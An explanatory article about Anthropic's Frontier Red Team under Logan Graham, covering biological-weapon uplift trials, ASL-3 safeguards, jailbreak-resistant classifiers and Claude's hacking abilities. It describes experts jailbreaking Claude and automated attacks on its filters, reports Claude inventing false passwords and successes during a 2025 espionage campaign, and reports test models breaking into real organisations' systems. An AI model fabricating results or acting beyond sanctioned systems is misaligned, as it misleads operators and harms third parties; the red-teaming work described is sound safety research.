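# Logan Graham and Anthropic's Frontier Red Team: testing AI models for national-security risks

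## Logan Graham and the team that tests Claude for dangerous abilities

Logan Graham leads the Frontier Red Team at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a red team is a group that attacks something to find its weak points. Graham's researchers test whether Claude could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it could carry out a long task with little human help. Anthropic uses the results to decide how tightly to guard a new model, and publishes many of them.

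Graham's CV, filed with the US Congress in December 2025, lists an economics degree from the University of British Columbia and a doctorate from Oxford, where Graham was a Rhodes scholar. The doctorate was on causality and interpretability in machine learning (roughly, how a system can reason about causes, and how people can understand its decisions). In 2019 Graham worked on machine learning for biology at X, Google's laboratory for long-shot projects. Graham then advised the UK prime minister on AI, research funding and technology security from July 2020 to July 2022, and joined Anthropic in November 2022.

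Graham claims in the CV to have "conceived of" and written Britain's National AI Strategy, and to have built the first system for testing whether advanced models threaten national security. Graham also describes the present job as "evaluating and enhancing" the abilities of AI models. The two activities are hard to separate, because researchers have to help a model hack as well as it can to learn how good it could be at hacking.

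Sources differ on when the team was founded. Goldman (2025), in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models*, a profile in *Fortune* magazine, wrote that Graham helped found it in 2022. But in *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, a reply to the British government from after July 2023, Anthropic wrote that a former UK official, almost certainly Graham, was still "launching a new research team" for this work. The work probably began before the team was formed.

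An ordinary security red team attacks its own employer's systems so that the employer can fix the holes before a real intruder finds them. Graham told Goldman that the Frontier Red Team instead protects society from Anthropic's own products. It studies what harm someone could do with the current model, and what next year's model will do that this one cannot. The difference affects Anthropic's incentives, because much of the damage from ignoring Graham's team would fall on other people, whereas a company that ignores an ordinary red team mostly hurts itself.

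### How the team tests a model

An evaluation is a test that measures what a model can do or tends to do. Some look like exams, while others set a practical task. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, the model has to break into a deliberately insecure program and retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag", which a computer can check.

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes a trial project on biology in which the method for testing more dangerous subjects took shape. Researchers and outside specialists first wrote a threat model that set out which information is dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how accurate and how frequent an AI model's good answers must be before they matter. Making a weapon takes many correct steps in a row, so one alarming answer proves little. Over six months, the team then spent more than 150 hours with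 biosecurity experts, who learned to jailbreak Claude (get it past its refusals). They worked on a private version without the monitoring that covers the public product. The team used the experts' judgements to build quantitative tests, which it aimed to automate and repeat on later models.

The experts found that Claude produced expert-level knowledge rarely in most areas but frequently in some, and that larger models did better. Anthropic thought the added danger was small at the time but growing fast, and warned that it could become real within two to three years. It also found that changing the training and filtering the model's output reduced harmful answers.

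Much of the work is getting a model to do its best. If Claude fails a test because it refuses, the result shows little about what a determined attacker could get from it. *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* (Heaton, 2025), a recruiting post by a team member, listed among the jobs on offer building software that would "squeeze the best possible performance from models".

High scores still do not show that a model makes anyone more dangerous, so the team measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. In a study described in Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), novices worked on paper through a scenario about acquiring a biological weapon, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Those with Claude seemed to do better, but even their best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The study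 was small and involved no lab work, so it supports little more than the claim that Claude gave novices some uplift on paper.

Graham has also pointed out that the abilities his team tests are dual-use, meaning they can help or harm. In the 60 Minutes interview reported in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* (November 2025), he said that a model that could help make a biological weapon could usually use the same skills to help make vaccines. Removing those skills would therefore also remove much of what makes the model useful.

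The team's March 2025 progress post describes its purpose as "early warning". The team aims to find tests that current models fail and to keep running them. With Carnegie Mellon University, it built practice networks of about 50 computers. No model could attack them successfully on its own, but with a set of tools that researchers had written for the purpose, Claude could reproduce an attack resembling a known theft of personal data from a credit-reporting agency. The unaided failures make the test useful, because when a model first succeeds without the tools, defenders will learn that models have become more capable, with luck before criminals do. In *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*, a July 2026 interview with Fox Business, Graham also argued for testing models early, before they reach the real world.

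All this assumes that AI models will keep improving. Graham told Goldman about being "AGI-pilled" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual work), which Graham defined as believing that AI models will just keep getting better. Graham added that people who choose to join the team are probably more AGI-pilled than most. Graham's definition is milder than the term suggests, since it gives no date or end point, but a team that holds this belief may be slow to notice a plateau. There has been no plateau so far. On Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag problems, the share Anthropic's best model could solve rose from about 5% to about a third in the year to March 2025, and 2026 models are far stronger.

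### From a test result to a safeguard

Anthropic's self-imposed Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) requires the company to act on the red team's findings by applying stricter safeguards to models with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic decides in advance which abilities count as dangerous, such as significantly helping someone obtain or make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The red team then evaluates a new model for them. If the results suggest that the model has such an ability, or if Anthropic can no longer be confident that it doesn't, the company tightens security around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and blocks dangerous answers. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model released under one such set of measures, AI Safety Level 3.

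The main weakness is in how the tests relate to the threshold. The threshold concerns what people could do in the world, the tests only approximate that, and Anthropic itself judges how good the approximation is. Outsiders provide a partial check. American and British government institutes tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its release, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, examines Claude's nuclear knowledge in a classified setting because the secrets belong to the government.

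Some researchers doubt that anyone can do this well yet. Goldman quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as saying that "we don't have a method of safely and effectively testing these kinds of systems". Incidents disclosed in 2026 gave some support to his concern about safety. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case that the first search had missed. All four happened in evaluations from one outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The models also ran without their usual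 cyber safeguards. This is standard in such tests and necessary for finding out what the models can do, but it leaves one less barrier between them and real systems if the test environment is not properly isolated.

### Size, place in the company and focus

The team is small for the attention it gets. It had 11 people when the Wall Street Journal profiled it in December 2024, according to a summary in the newsletter Ben's Bites. Goldman reported about 15 in September 2025, and Graham's CV lists the same number plus dozens of outside contractors. *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* (The Decoder, March 2026) reports that the new Anthropic Institute has around 30 people from three teams, including Graham's. The CBS report's figure of "about 60 research teams" is for the whole company.

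When Goldman visited, the team belonged to Anthropic's policy division under Jack Clark, a co-founder, while the company's other safety and security teams reported to its technical leadership. Clark called the placement "very intentional", because the team was meant to produce evidence for public debate as well as for the company's own decisions. Some months earlier, Heaton had described the team as part of both the policy and the research organisations. In March 2026 Anthropic made the team part of the Institute, which Clark leads as Head of Public Benefit, and put Public Policy under a different head, Sarah Heck. Graham's team therefore stayed under Clark but was separated from the people who argue for Anthropic's positions in Washington. That separation may be incomplete, since *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)*, an undated Anthropic job advert still online in May 2026,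 places the team within the "Policy organization", though the advert may just be old.

The team's subjects have changed too. Heaton listed small sub-teams for autonomy (a model's ability to pursue a task over hours, days or weeks with little human help), biosecurity and cybersecurity. Anthropic named the same three fields on the team's blog in 2025. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page listed "cybersecurity, national security, and autonomous systems" instead, and its newest posts were about software security and cryptography.

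Anthropic does not explain on the page why it no longer mentions biosecurity by name. The closest thing to a reason is in the job advert, which gives the team's focus for 2026 as self-improving, highly autonomous systems, especially those that can act on physical equipment. Graham told Fox Business in July that he had concentrated on cybersecurity for the previous six months. Anthropic still works on biological risks. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes a revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* the company reported in October that it had built an automated system for attacking its own biological-weapons filters. The most likely explanation is therefore that other groups have taken over much of the biology work, though "national security" is broad enough to leave some of it with Graham.

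### Publicity and the charge of marketing

The team has a duty to publish, and Goldman found no comparable group with one. Graham described the task as finding risks as fast as possible "and telling the world about them". But Anthropic shared the details of the 2023 biology findings only with selected governments and laboratories, and Graham said that the team had worked out what is too sensitive to share. Clark told Goldman that some of the team's tests are impossible to game because nobody has published them. Keeping tests private is sound practice, since a model cannot have memorised answers that were never online, but it also means that outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for the scores.

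Journalists have described the team differently. The Wall Street Journal covered it in a story about self-policing, in which companies largely decide for themselves whether their AI is capable of superhuman harm. 60 Minutes also stressed that Congress doesn't require safety testing. It showed the team checking each new Claude for the damage it could do, and said that most major AI companies have similar teams. Goldman agreed that OpenAI and Google DeepMind run such tests, but presented the publicity around Anthropic's team as unusual and wrote that the team serves as marketing, in addition to probing risks and informing people. The headline of Goldman's article describes the team as "burnishing the company's reputation for safety".

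Wendy Anderson, a former US Defense Department official, told Goldman that companies known for safety and openness gain credibility with regulators, help shape the rules and win access to the most valuable government work. Goldman also interviewed Jen Weedon, who studies red teaming at Columbia University. Weedon said that a red team's place in the organisation shapes its incentives, and that Anthropic's choice shows how "security and safety talk doubles as strategy". Neither claimed that the findings were false.

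Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of regulatory capture, by which he would frighten lawmakers into rules that favour Anthropic over its rivals. In 2026 the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport made a newer version of this accusation, "doom trolling", in an essay excerpted on the aggregator TagTeam. His example was an Anthropic report on AI that designs its own successor, in which the company favoured slowing down if possible and then explained why it would probably have to continue.

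Amodei called Huang's accusation "an outrageous lie". On 60 Minutes, he answered the milder charge of "safety theater" by saying that some of the company's warnings "can be verified now", while others depend on the future. In the same interview, as Fortune (2025) reported, he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making such decisions and asked for regulation. This does not really answer Huang, who objects to that request. Graham replies that the public needs to know about the risks, and Clark says the team exists mainly to produce "safety insights rather than product ones". But Clark also expects the work to lead to a far larger market for AI, and Anthropic wrote in the March 2025 post that testing "helps us move faster, not slower".

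Anthropic's commercial interest is hardly in dispute. Whether it biases the team's findings is harder to say, partly because the company can benefit from either kind of result. Alarming results bring attention and influence, and reassuring ones let it release a product. The team has published both. In March 2025 it reported that Claude could not reliably guide a novice through the key practical steps of acquiring a biological weapon, a finding that a company intent on spreading fear would have little reason to publicize. The break-ins of 2026 were embarrassing for Anthropic, although it looked for them only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. Huang's charge is strongest when Graham calls for industry-wide testing standards, as he did on Fox Business, because Anthropic already has the staff to meet them and a smaller rival may not. But OpenAI and Google also have such staff, so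 the rules would give Anthropic little advantage over its largest competitors.

Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, suggested to Goldman that Anthropic be judged by whether it will put its business second when its own policy team raises a legitimate national-security concern, a test that doesn't depend on reading anyone's motives. Lin said in September 2025 that nobody could yet know whether it would.

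## Biological weapons tests and the releases they affected

Graham told 60 Minutes that the team concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, CBS News reported. He also said that the same skills are usually useful for making both weapons and vaccines. Because of this overlap, if Anthropic trained Claude to refuse anything that touches on dangerous microbes, nearly everyone it refused would be a student, a doctor or a researcher, and the rare attacker could still try a textbook or another company's model.

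Whether refusals are worth hindering research depends on uplift, or how much Claude adds to what a search engine provides. Refusals protect nobody if it adds nothing, but they are well worth frustrating many biologists if it can make a hopeless amateur competent. The "usually" in Graham's remark also matters. Skill at rescuing a failed experiment is useful in any laboratory, but few people have an innocent need for a complete plan to acquire a weapon, so a filter aimed at such plans should hinder researchers much less than a general refusal would.

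In a March 2025 progress post, Anthropic reported that within a year Claude had gone from below the level of world-class virologists to comfortably above it on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Claude also beat experts at planning how to copy pieces of DNA, but was still worse at reading scientific figures. These scores suggest that a trained biologist would find the model useful, but they don't show what a beginner could do with it.

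### The ten-day delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In February 2025, five members of Graham's team were at a conference in Santa Clara, California, when they learned that a controlled trial suggested the next Claude model could help terrorists make biological weapons. They spent hours in a hotel room going over the results but still did not know whether the model was safe. Anthropic delayed the release of the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by ten days.

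The story comes from a *TIME* magazine investigation, which the Ukrainian site Hvylya summarised. Harry Booth and Billy Perrigo wrote the magazine's March 2026 cover story on Anthropic. In *Behind my first TIME cover*, Booth thanked an Anthropic employee for providing "deep access", so the hotel-room scene is probably the company's own flattering recollection.

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the technical report published with the model, details the trial that the March 2025 post summarised. Participants in this paper exercise had 12 hours over two days to write their plans, and those with Claude used a version without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed scheme. Anthropic ran the exercise once with its own employees and once with outsiders supplied by a contractor, Sepal.

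Anthropic had set two measures. An average score of 80% among the people using Claude would indicate an ability that calls for ASL-3 safeguards, while a score below 50% would suggest that they had got several key steps wrong. The second measure was the ratio between the two groups' scores. By Anthropic's analysis, a fivefold uplift in a realistic trial would add significant risk, and an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. The company applied nearly the same limits to its paper exercise, which it called conservative because a real attacker would also need materials, practical skill and persistence. This assumes that practical obstacles would shrink the model's advantage. They might not, because Claude seemed to be good at helping when an experiment had just gone wrong, and a paper exercise gives it no chance to do that.

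The outsiders averaged 24% without Claude and 50% with it, and the employees averaged 27% and 57%, an uplift of about 2.1 times in both groups. Individual scores varied widely, and one employee using Claude scored 91%, which may have caused some of the alarm. Even the best plan would have failed, so a high score from Deloitte evidently did not mean that a plan would work.

The other tests were inconclusive. The model scored 69.7% on a long virology task, where Anthropic would have ruled out the dangerous ability below 50% and ruled it in above 80%. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, short of the 27 that Anthropic had chosen as a warning level. But it did so well on a public test of laboratory skills that Anthropic stopped treating that test as able to rule anything out.

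Normally Graham's team writes a report, a separate internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticises it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. This time the first results "revealed complex patterns", and the two teams had several extra rounds of argument, which probably took up much of the ten days. Anthropic concluded that the model was far enough below the threshold to be released under ASL-2, its ordinary safeguards. It also promised to speed up work on filters and warned of "a substantial probability" that the next model would need ASL-3.

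According to the system card, Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed about as well in the trial as the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was already on sale. This was reassuring about the release, but it also meant that some of whatever had worried the team in Santa Clara was already on the market. Anthropic ran the trial on earlier versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and did not repeat it on the released version. It checked only that the final model's automated scores fell within the same range.

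### Claude Opus 4 and the precautionary use of ASL-3

The warning about the next model came true within three months. Anthropic repeated the trial for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, with groups of 8 to 10 outsiders. Those with only the internet averaged 25% and those with Claude Opus 4 63%, a 2.53-fold uplift. Every participant still made critical errors. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released alongside it, gave a 1.70-fold uplift and stayed under ASL-2.

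The uplift of 2.53 was below the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company took the more cautious view that it was too close to that limit to rule out the danger. Deloitte's specialists also saw substantially more risk in some parts of the process, and the model scored 83% on one of two long virology tasks, above the level that counted as evidence of the dangerous ability.

In *Activating ASL-3 protections*, Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards. It applied them because it could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold. It said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that the model had not crossed the threshold.

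Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as if it had reached ASL-3, which people easily mistake for a finding that the model can help a novice make a weapon. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the company for changing an earlier commitment. One reader of the post was unsure how a model that had "reached ASL-3" differed from one that Anthropic merely treated as if it had, and wondered whether the provisional wording meant that the company had not technically broken the commitment. The suspicion is reasonable. Calling safeguards provisional lets a company act early, which is good, but it also lets the company put off admitting that its model is dangerous and doing anything it has promised to do once that is established.

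*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined whether the tests supported the decision. The tests do support it, mainly because little evidence is needed to say that a danger cannot be ruled out. They would not have supported the claim that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, because the trial was small and the marking was unstable. When Deloitte revised its marking scheme, the uplift from Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from about 2.1 to 1.53, a change about twice the gap between Claude Opus 4's result and the 2.8 limit.

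The main ASL-3 defence against misuse is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check what users type and what Claude answers, and block a narrow range of CBRN material. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of harmful and harmless conversations. They are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that reliably get past the safeguards and draw out one dangerous answer after another. Anthropic does not try to withhold single facts that anyone can look up. It also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and trains new classifiers on artificial variations of those it discovers.

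Anthropic listed more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, this makes copying them slow and gives the company time to notice. The controls are meant to stop capable criminals and similar groups, and Anthropic did not claim that they would stop a determined government.

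Anthropic admitted that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions. They would therefore still hinder researchers in the way Graham's argument implies, though they should do so much less than a general refusal would.

### Nuclear secrets and the government classifier

In biology, Anthropic can hire experts and write its own tests. For nuclear weapons, it cannot check Claude's answers against classified facts, so it runs no tests of its own and relies on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a formal partner since February 2024 according to Anthropic's system cards. The agency gives the company only general measurements and guidance. Anthropic therefore has a limited view of the nuclear tests, much as the public has a limited view of Anthropic's biology tests, because the company keeps some of their thresholds and results secret.

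The partners then moved from testing to monitoring. Nuclear physics, like biology, is dual-use, since the principles behind a reactor also apply to a bomb. With the NNSA and US national laboratories, Anthropic built a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. It was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests. Anthropic has since used it on real conversations with Claude and says early data look good. It also planned to share the approach with other AI companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

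Despite its 96% accuracy, the classifier could flag far more harmless conversations than dangerous ones, because dangerous ones are presumably very rare. Suppose that 100 of every million conversations about nuclear topics were dangerous, and that the classifier misjudged 4% of each kind. It would catch 96 of the 100, but it would also flag about 40,000 harmless conversations. That could be acceptable if a flag only leads to a closer look, and Anthropic describes the classifier as one part of a broader system. If a flag led straight to a ban, most of the people banned would be harmless users, such as physics students.

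### How well the trials measure the danger

Russell's doubt that anyone can test these systems safely and effectively has some support in Anthropic's own reports. The company does not know how uplift in written plans translates into uplift in the real world, and says its best estimates rest on a probabilistic model. The experts it consulted mostly agreed that hands-on skill matters, but some thought people exaggerate how much of a barrier it is. If those experts are right, a good written plan is more dangerous than Anthropic assumes. The company said in May 2025 that it had funded longer studies of practical skills.

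There is also little to compare the results with. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025), a survey of seven AI developers, lists one such trial for Anthropic and none for the other six, which include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic deserves credit for running trials with real people, which are slow and hard to organise. But the figures come from one company's trials and depend on one firm's marking, so an error in the design could affect all of them.

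The 2025 trials tested novices, who spent two days writing plans, but as the models have improved, it has become less clear whether they could also help experts. In September 2026, WDBO reported that Anthropic said older models such as Claude Opus 4 had been "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Its safeguards for those models had mostly aimed to keep beginners from recreating known weapons. For its current models, Anthropic said, the evidence was "no longer certain". The novice trials cannot settle the question because experts already know much of what the novices had to ask Claude. Testing uplift for experts would require scarce participants and tasks that could themselves be dangerous.

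McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, wrote that the company had blocked several accounts whose use of its models could support the development of biological weapons. The users may not have been trying to build weapons, since Graham's own argument implies that a vaccine researcher's questions might look much the same. The blocked accounts show that Anthropic's monitoring finds suspicious use and that the worry is not purely theoretical, but they don't show how much Claude helped anyone.

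Anthropic has clearer evidence about its filters than about uplift, since a jailbreak either works or fails. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding as many jailbreaks of its chemical and biological filters as the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme combined. In October it declared the goal met, almost three months early, after comparing its automated attacker with the results of rewards it had offered between April and September for breaking its biological-weapons filters. This doesn't show whether the material behind the filters is dangerous, but it makes the cautious policy of filtering before the danger is certain more credible.

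### From required safeguards to voluntary pauses

Lin had asked whether Anthropic would put a security finding before its business. In 2025 the company did so to a modest extent. It delayed sales of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by ten days, which is a long time in this industry, and accepted the expense of ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. Both models still went on sale, and neither case tested whether Anthropic would delay a release for months over a security finding.

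At that time the RSP at least required Anthropic to have the stricter safeguards in place for a model that needed them. In February 2026 the company weakened that requirement by dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally. According to TBPN Digest's news summary *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026), the revised policy in effect allows Anthropic, under certain conditions, to release models it has classed as dangerous. The company cited competition and the lack of federal rules. A spokeswoman told *TIME* that the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and said that the change was unrelated to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude.

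A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while the others continue, customers will move to the others and the world may be no safer. But Anthropic knew it had competitors when it promised to pause, and such a promise matters most when competition makes it hard to keep. Graham's team can still report that a model is dangerous, but since February Anthropic's leaders have had more discretion over how to respond. Graham does not expect anyone else to step in. He told *TIME* that some people who grew up in a peaceful world imagine there is a room full of adults somewhere who know how to fix things, but "There is no room in the first place." If he is right, companies' rules for themselves matter a great deal, which makes it awkward that Anthropic loosened its own.

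The pressure grew when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. McQue (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* that critics thought the listing would test the company's promise to put safety ahead of commercial success. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It would also delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

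This hold is better evidence for Anthropic on Lin's question than the ten days in 2025, because it has no fixed end and came less than two weeks after the company gained public shareholders. But it is voluntary, and Amodei tied it to the quality of the filters, with no published test score that would end it. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether Anthropic will lift it because the filters have become good enough or because a competitor has released something better.

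## Cyberattacks: the 2025 espionage campaign and the restricted release of Claude Mythos

Graham's team can only estimate how much Claude would help someone make a biological weapon, but in cybersecurity it has real attacks to study. On 17 December 2025, Graham testified before two subcommittees of the U.S. House Committee on Homeland Security about how fast models had improved at hacking. Two years earlier, models had failed most basic tasks. A year later they could do them reliably, and by 2025 they had begun to beat people in some head-to-head competitions.

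The trend has continued. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* is a report by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models, on the model Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model solved expert-level capture-the-flag problems 73% of the time. No model could solve problems at that level before April 2025.

### The Chinese espionage campaign

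In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software. It concluded that a group sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party was using Claude to spy on about 30 targets, which Graham described as foreign governments and global companies. Human operators chose the targets. Claude surveyed several at once, looked for weak points, tried to break in, and sorted whatever it extracted by intelligence value. Only a small number of the attempts succeeded.

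Graham told Congress that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, and estimated that one operator using it had matched a team of ten. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and the second seems high. If people did the other 10 to 20 percent of the tasks, and every task took the same effort, Claude would have multiplied each person's output by five to ten. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude often invented results, such as false passwords or successes that had not happened, and the operators had to check everything.

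Graham conceded other limits. People still had to approve moving from surveying a target to attacking it, using stolen passwords, and the final choice of what to take. Claude used only techniques that security specialists already knew. So the campaign is evidence that AI makes espionage cheaper and faster, but not that it makes it more inventive. Cheaper espionage is still a serious problem, since a shortage of skilled people limits how many targets a spy agency can attack at once.

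Anthropic blamed China with "high confidence". It cited the network the attackers used, their choice of targets and their working hours, which matched the Chinese workday, including lunch breaks and national holidays. Working hours are easy to fake, so the technical evidence matters more. Anthropic said it was sharing that evidence with partners.

The attackers hid their purpose from Claude and their identity from Anthropic. Anthropic detected them within two weeks of their first confirmed attack. An automated system flagged their activity, and people then investigated. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the targets and worked with the authorities.

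Seth Magaziner, a congressman from Rhode Island, asked why this had taken so long and suggested that any request to look for weaknesses should raise an instant flag. Graham replied that the attackers had been well resourced and that Anthropic had caught them in the end. An instant flag would mostly catch legitimate users, as in biology, but two weeks is a long time when software can work on many targets in parallel, and it was too long for a few of the victims. Another congressman, Morgan Luttrell, asked what would happen once attacks no longer involved people, since Anthropic had needed people to find this one. Graham said he was "enormously optimistic" about using AI to find such attacks, and his written statement mentions prototypes for detecting autonomous attacks early.

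### What Graham asked Congress for

Graham wanted Congress to write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. He argued that the government can judge models' hacking ability better than any company can, because its agencies know how adversaries operate and much of that knowledge is sensitive. He added that the tests help Anthropic launch models faster and with more confidence. Writing CAISI into law would make it harder to close, but would not by itself require companies to submit models.

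CAISI can also test models from companies that have signed no agreement, as long as anyone can download the weights. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) examined an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released in June 2026. The model's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Knowing that the gap was about four months helps people decide how quickly to fix American systems.

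Graham's second request was for faster sharing of threat information between AI companies and with the government, including warnings about new model abilities before anyone uses them in an attack. When a congressman asked whether he was comfortable with the current rate, he said, "It should always happen faster and more." He could not name the part of the Department of Homeland Security that Anthropic worked with, and did not know how much of such incidents it could see. He may not handle that relationship, but his answers gave little sign that the existing channels work well.

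He also wanted defenders to have access to models, and asked the government to identify the infrastructure that most needs protection. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes a trial of AI-assisted defense with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Defenders there rebuild known attacks to test whether their systems would detect them. The researchers used Claude to rebuild an attack on a simulated water treatment plant in three hours, a job they estimated would normally take weeks. The trial required both the laboratory's realistic plant and Anthropic's model.

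### The dispute over chips for China

Graham's last proposal was to keep limiting exports of advanced AI chips to China. He thought the spies had used an American model because American models were the best, and that export controls had helped keep them ahead. Because the model was Anthropic's, the company could also see the spies at work and shut them out. If Chinese developers could train equally capable models, he warned, "We simply won't see the attacks coming."

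President Trump had recently decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Magaziner asked whether any witness would defend the decision, and none did. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has defended such sales elsewhere. He argues that if Chinese companies cannot buy American chips, they will buy Chinese ones. Nvidia's Chinese rivals would then get the money and customers they need to catch up, and the United States would lose its influence over the technology. Royal Hansen of Google made a related point at the hearing, though not about chips for China, when he said that American technology should be the "railroad gauge of the 21st Century".

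The disagreement is partly about timing. Controls could slow Chinese AI for a few years and still strengthen the Chinese chip industry in the long run, and Graham cared most about 2026 and 2027. The four-month gap that CAISI found suggests the controls had not delayed China's progress in AI hacking by much, although nobody knows how small the gap would have been without them. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) quoted Pukar Hamal, head of SecurityPal AI, who thought China still lacked the chips and data to compete at the frontier. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain from the controls even if they did nothing for security.

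### What Claude Mythos could do

Four months after the hearing, Anthropic had a model that it would not put on general sale. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a post Graham co-wrote, reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs that found it cost less than $20,000 in total and also found several dozen other problems. The model's hacking ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, not from training specifically to hack.

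An attacker needs both a flaw and an exploit, which is a working method of using the flaw to do something forbidden. Mythos Preview differed most from earlier models in its ability to produce exploits. Given flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, though in a test version without some of the browser's usual defences. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

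The AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But the network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

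Security writer Bruce Schneier, in a short post titled *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called it "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Axios reported that researchers had already found many of the same bugs without it. Anthropic's case can survive this objection, because its team's main worry was the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026). Epoch AI compared about fifteen hacking benchmarks and also found a major advance in building exploits. If Schneier is right about finding flaws, though, many organisations could have started fixing their software with models already on sale, as Carlini and colleagues themselves advised.

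### Project Glasswing and the repair backlog

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to win in the end. They compare language models to fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard defensive tool. A company can check its own code before selling it, while attackers have to wait for the finished product, and a flaw that the company removes is gone for every attacker. Until companies have removed these flaws, the danger is that a new model can suddenly find and exploit the many that remain in old software.

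Anthropic therefore gave defenders access first, through Project Glasswing. Graham told Fox Business that the aim was to give them a head start on patching. He called the project "a major success" and praised Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for thinking about how industry should prioritise and distribute fixes. The project began with twelve major technology partners and later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

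The partners search their own software, while Anthropic searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Outside security firms try to reproduce many of the flaws Claude finds there before Anthropic tells the maintainers. The maintainers then normally have 90 days to fix a flaw before its details become public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update, reported that the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

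Repairs to open-source software have been much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 repairs, or 6%, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and counted 629 repairs, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026). These figures cover all Claude models and exclude the partners' own software. They may miss some repairs, since maintainers do not always announce them, but a repair protects users only after they install it.

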